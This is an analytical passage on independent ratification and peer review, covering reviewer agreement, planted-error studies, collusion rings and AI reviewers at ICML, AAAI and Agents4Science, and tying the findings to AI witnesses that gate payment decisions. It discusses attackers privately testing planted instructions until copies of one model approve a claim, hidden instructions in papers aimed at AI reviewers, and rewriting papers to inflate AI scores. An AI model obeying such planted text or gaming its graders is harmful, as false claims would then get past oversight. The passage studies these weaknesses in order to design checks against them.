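Several of the reasons why nurses skip checks do not apply to AI witnesses. An AI witness does not get tired at the end of a shift, colleagues do not interrupt it, and the gate can start a second witness whenever one is needed. The gate can also refuse any vote that leaves out a required step, although a model can report every step and still judge the claim badly.

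The earlier anchoring experiments with GPT-4.1 showed that priming carries over. The bribery experiments give another reason to seal votes and count them as first cast, because one determined participant can talk another out of a veto during discussion.

Using copies of one model as witnesses makes the accomplice problem worse. Someone who wants to corrupt five officials has to approach each of them, and any one might refuse or report the attempt. Five copies of one model may all respond to the same planted instruction. An attacker who can also use that model can try different instructions in private until one works, then submit it to the gate. This testing gives the attacker the kind of information the intermediary supplied in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Drawing witnesses at random from several models restores some of the attacker's uncertainty, provided the same instruction doesn't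 work on all of them.

Much of the Gujarat reform could apply directly here. If the proposer, or the company that runs it, can choose and pay for its ratifiers, it has a reason to prefer lenient ones. It could also try several models and submit only an approval. The payment team should therefore have someone else choose the witnesses, pay for them from a separate budget, and repeat a random sample of their checks against the live system. The repeated checks should include rejected notes, because a witness that rejects everything would otherwise appear to make no mistakes.

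The effect on the witnesses would be different, however. Auditors in Gujarat knew they could lose income or a certificate, whereas a model has no licence or savings to lose and does not become more careful because the team has removed another model from the panel. The team can use the results to replace a poor witness, reduce its weight or have it retrained. This may improve later decisions, but it does not reproduce what happened in Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more honestly as soon as their incentives changed.

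Financial and legal penalties can still influence the people and companies behind a model. A contract could make a supplier pay for errors that the repeated checks reveal, giving it a reason to test its witnesses before the payment team relies on them. For a decision such as changing the payment provider, the team can also require a named person to approve the recommendation and take responsibility for the result. That person needs enough time and access to examine the evidence. Otherwise, their signature is no better as a check than a second nurse's initials on a dose that only the first nurse calculated.

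## Peer review as a test of independent ratification

Scientific journals have long relied on expert approval. Authors submit a paper, usually two to four reviewers judge it, and an editor decides whether to publish it. The authors are the proposers, the reviewers are the ratifiers, and the editor is the gate, although reviewers only advise and the editor can overrule them. At large computer science conferences, which publish full papers, an "area chair" collects each paper's reviews and recommends a decision to more senior colleagues.

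Reviewers judge whether a paper is new and important as well as whether it is right. Three reviewers can agree about a paper and all miss its main error, or disagree because each has noticed something different. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right or that they judged independently.

### How often reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend half of all papers, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5%. Another measure, the intraclass correlation, averaged 0.34, so about a third of the variation in ratings was between papers and the rest was between reviewers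 of the same paper. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues consider the studies that report high agreement less credible.

Kappa can be low even when reviewers usually agree. If two reviewers each recommend 90% of papers, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 85%. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* used a different statistic and found that reviewers at a German journal agreed substantially on acceptance, though not on rejection.

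How often reviewers agree also depends on what they are asked. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 journals, reviewers at least partly agreed about the flow and structure of 72% of manuscripts. The figure was only 53% for whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% for the statistics, the two judgments a gate depends on most.

#### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021, the committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same paper.

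| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance. If decisions in 2021 had been random, each committee would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The conference had also grown more than fivefold without becoming noticeably less consistent. But a second set of reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

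When the organisers asked chairs about the 2021 papers that had split the committees, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so anyone who saw only one committee's votes would have thought the decision was clear.

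Being more selective made the choice more arbitrary. The committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists. Chairs also considered how many people a paper would interest, so the selections were partly a matter of taste. Still, the small overlap suggests that raising a threshold helps only if the ratifiers can tell apart candidates near the new threshold.

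### Noise or different knowledge

Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into three parts to find out where the disagreement came from: the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation that remained after they removed harshness.

Personal opinion may account for more than half of the variation between scores. If it accounted for exactly half, averaging three scores would cancel out enough of it to give the two committees' averages a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Those figures would fit a model in which opinion accounts for about 70% of the variation, close to the two-thirds that Bornmann and colleagues' average implies.

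A reviewer's personal opinion might come from a careless reading, or from knowledge that the other reviewers lack. Suppose one reviewer finds an error in a proof, and another knows that someone published the same result ten years ago. Their scores may differ, but together they tell the editor more than two reviewers who both found the error. The editor has to read their reasons to benefit from this, because a low score changes the average by the same amount whether it comes from a fatal objection or a bad mood.

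More consistent decisions would not necessarily be better. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers for having many references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They also argue that it may be better for reviewers' mistakes to vary, since a mistake that every committee shares would always exclude the same kind of paper.

They used each paper's citation count seven years later as evidence of whether the decisions were correct. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. Reviewers therefore seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. However, citations measure influence rather than truth, and a correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high.

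### Errors planted in papers

Researchers can measure detection more directly by inserting errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three such papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major errors, and reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training courses made little difference to how many errors they found.

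At that rate, one reviewer catches about 29% of major errors, and three independent reviewers would together catch about 64%. The real figure is probably lower because some errors are harder for every reviewer to catch. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported the most commonly detected error, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

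Other trials had similar results. *The Peer Review Process* describes one from 1998 in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper and no reviewer found more than five. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a fictitious paper's results did not support its conclusions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. These rates depend on how obvious the experimenters made the errors, so they do not give a general detection rate.

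*(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that reviewers seldom have access to the data or the program behind an analysis, and would not have time to check them anyway. Often they can check only whether a paper is consistent with itself, which puts them in the same position as ratifiers who see only the outdated payment page.

Review works better when the reviewer has the source and a narrower task. At the IEDB, a database of results from published immunology papers, a second curator checks the first one's entries. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* reports that second curators found problems in the records of 72 of 97 papers, including 102 mistakes and 74 cases of missing data. The analysis did not measure how many problems they missed.

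A checklist can also narrow the reviewer's task. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers with an online checklist were better than journals' usual process at noticing when reports of medical trials left out necessary information. However, a paper that reports every item on the checklist can still be wrong.

### Whether reviewers are independent

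Many journals let authors suggest reviewers. Editors in small fields may need these suggestions, but authors have an obvious reason to suggest lenient reviewers, just as the factories in Gujarat did when they chose their own auditors. An author who gives a false email address for a suggested reviewer could review their own paper, which is a Sybil attack on a quorum of two or three. Editors can prevent this by finding the address themselves and choosing at least some reviewers the author did not suggest.

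In a collusion ring, researchers secretly agree to review one another's papers favourably. Requiring separate identities does not prevent this, because the members are real people with genuine qualifications. Choosing reviewers at random helps only if enough people are qualified. Suppose an author has four accomplices and needs two favourable reviews out of three. If the editor draws from 50 qualified reviewers, the accomplices get at least two places 1.4% of the time. If only 12 people are qualified, this rises to 24%. Letting reviewers request particular papers makes it even easier for a ring to get its members onto the right panels.

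Reviewers can also have competing interests without colluding. ICML, another large machine learning conference, requires qualified authors to review other people's submissions. This recruits experts, but many of the ratifiers then have their own proposals in the same competition.

In single-blind review, authors do not know who the reviewers are. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from reviewers, which should make it harder to favour a friend or a famous laboratory. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, found that hiding authors' identities did not change how often reviewers rejected papers. Blinding could still have affected which papers were rejected, if it helped some authors and hurt others equally. Members of a collusion ring can get around blinding by telling one another which papers to look for, and blinding does not prevent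 mistakes that honest reviewers share.

Peer review also doesn't keep reviewers' judgements independent once they start discussing a paper. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards. Reviewers may have learned something from the discussion, but it barely increased agreement between the committees. As with sealed votes, only the first scores should count as independent judgements.

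### How many reviews machines write

Reviewers who use the same language model may share its errors even if they never speak to each other. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of reviewers reported using AI, although this includes uses such as correcting grammar. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found that the share of reviews it classified as AI-generated at ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

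Fully machine-written reviews are harder to count. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used labels from the detector EditLens, which classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared EditLens with its own detector on the reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference.

| Classification | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
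|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

The detectors' results differ mainly on reviews that mix human and machine writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that a detector from the company behind EditLens misclassified about 3% of AI-polished human reviews as fully AI-generated. If that rate held at ICLR, such errors could account for at most three of the 21 percentage points. But nobody knows the true labels, so 5% and 21% are both possible.

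A reviewer's independence depends mainly on whether a model supplied the judgement or only the wording. A reviewer who finds a flaw and asks a model to tidy the sentence is still a witness, but one who asks the model for the paper's weaknesses and copies them out is passing on the model's judgement.

Conferences have tried to enforce this distinction. For its 2026 meeting, ICML barred some reviewers from using language models at all and let others use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to evaluate papers. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who gave the papers to a model. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML flagged about 1% of all reviews as violations by reviewers who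 had agreed to the ban, and then rejected 497 papers. ICML probably missed many violations, because a reviewer can avoid detection by removing the telltale text.

### Trials of AI help for reviewers

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested an AI system that commented on peer reviews. At ICLR 2025, they randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback, which reviewers could ignore. The system flagged vague criticisms for reviewers to make specific, answers in the paper that they might have overlooked, and rude remarks.

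Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, but the team had picked these cases from reviews that had adopted much of the feedback. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, which was not a statistically significant difference. The system seldom commented on misunderstandings because its designers wanted certainty before it did so. The trial therefore shows that AI can make reviews clearer and more useful to authors, but not that it helps reviewers catch errors.

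ICML also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to its 2026 policies. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that the policy had almost no effect on scores or reviewers' confidence, and about 27% of papers were accepted under each. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and chairs rated them slightly better. Many reviewers broke the rules, so the trial measured the effect of the policy, not the full effect of using a model. The two policies might also have led to different papers being accepted, even though the acceptance rates were similar.

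AAAI, a general AI conference, went further in its 2026 review process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human ones. The system examined each paper in several stages and could run code and search the web. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar each. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, so they supplied evidence but did not count as votes.

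Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors, but found them more likely to contain errors and to dwell on minor points. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised a concern a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and nobody checked whether the supposed errors were real. The results still favour adding an AI review to a human panel.

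### Whether AI reviewers repeat one another

On a panel made up entirely of AI reviewers, each additional reviewer might add little. Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers and compared the reviews by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when AI agents wrote them and 0.81 when humans did. The agents also reused stock questions. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

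Similar wording need not mean similar judgement, but the AI reviewers' scores were also similar. Two AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores and, by the earlier estimates, about 0.3 between two human reviewers. The AI reviewers therefore agreed with one another more than people usually do, but only weakly with people. This doesn't show who was right, because there was no independent measure of which papers were good. It does mean that an editor would probably learn less from adding a third AI reviewer than from adding a human.

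Authors can also learn what these reviewers score highly. Baumann and colleagues gave a model a paper together with its AI review and asked for a rewrite, which raised the AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average without any new research. Better writing may deserve a slightly higher score, but a proposer that can read a ratifier's comments and resubmit without limit can use the same method to get a false claim approved.

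#### A conference with AI authors and reviewers

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an online conference held in October 2025 that used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Each paper had to have an AI system as its main author, with humans as co-authors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 separately scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

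The three models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48, but their standards differed greatly. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. On the papers that humans also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by 2.73 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.91. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", whereas the human reviewer suspected that the authors had shown only their positive results. Because the scores were averaged, Gemini's leniency had a lot of influence. A paper with 3 from GPT-5, 3 from Claude and 6 from Gemini would have advanced, although two of its three reviewers had put it in the lower half of the scale.

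The human experts saw only papers that the models had rated highly, so we cannot tell from the conference how many good papers the models rejected. The results would have been more informative if the experts had also reviewed a random sample of the rejected papers.

A separate automated check searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one as possibly made up in about 56% of the submissions. Some of those references may exist but be hard to find, and an editor can settle that by looking for them, without another reviewer's opinion. Another check found two papers with hidden instructions meant to influence the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

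### Improvement, deterrence and replication

Defenders of peer review can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. Reviewers also ask authors to explain their methods, add missing details and tone down their conclusions, which can improve a paper that would have been accepted anyway. The evidence for this is modest. The systematic review of ways to improve peer review found only 22 randomised trials. In two of them, adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final papers, but both trials were at the same journal.

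Review may also deter poor work, because authors take more care when they expect experts to read it. This effect is hard to measure, since nobody can count the papers that authors decided not to submit. It is probably strongest for faults that reviewers can see. An author who invents data has less to fear from a reviewer who will never ask for the data. Rejection is also a mild penalty. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences. Many of these may have been good papers, but a careless author can also resubmit elsewhere. Most reviewers and authors do not face repeated measurements or accuracy payments like those in Gujarat.

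The best defence is that other researchers can still test a claim after publication. They may repeat an experiment, or build on a result and discover that it does not hold. A replication checks the claim against the world, as the test payment does, and can expose an error that every reviewer shared. If this happens reliably, journals can reasonably let some false claims through, because the alternative is to hold back more true ones.

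But nobody has to replicate a particular paper, and a failed replication may come only after others have relied on the result. Journals can retract papers, though *The Peer Review Process* warns that retraction is not infallible. The defence also depends on readers treating a new paper as a claim that may be wrong, whereas agents tend to treat a promoted note as settled. To rely on later checks as science does, the payment team would have to schedule those checks, starting with the notes other agents use most, and withdraw any note that failed.
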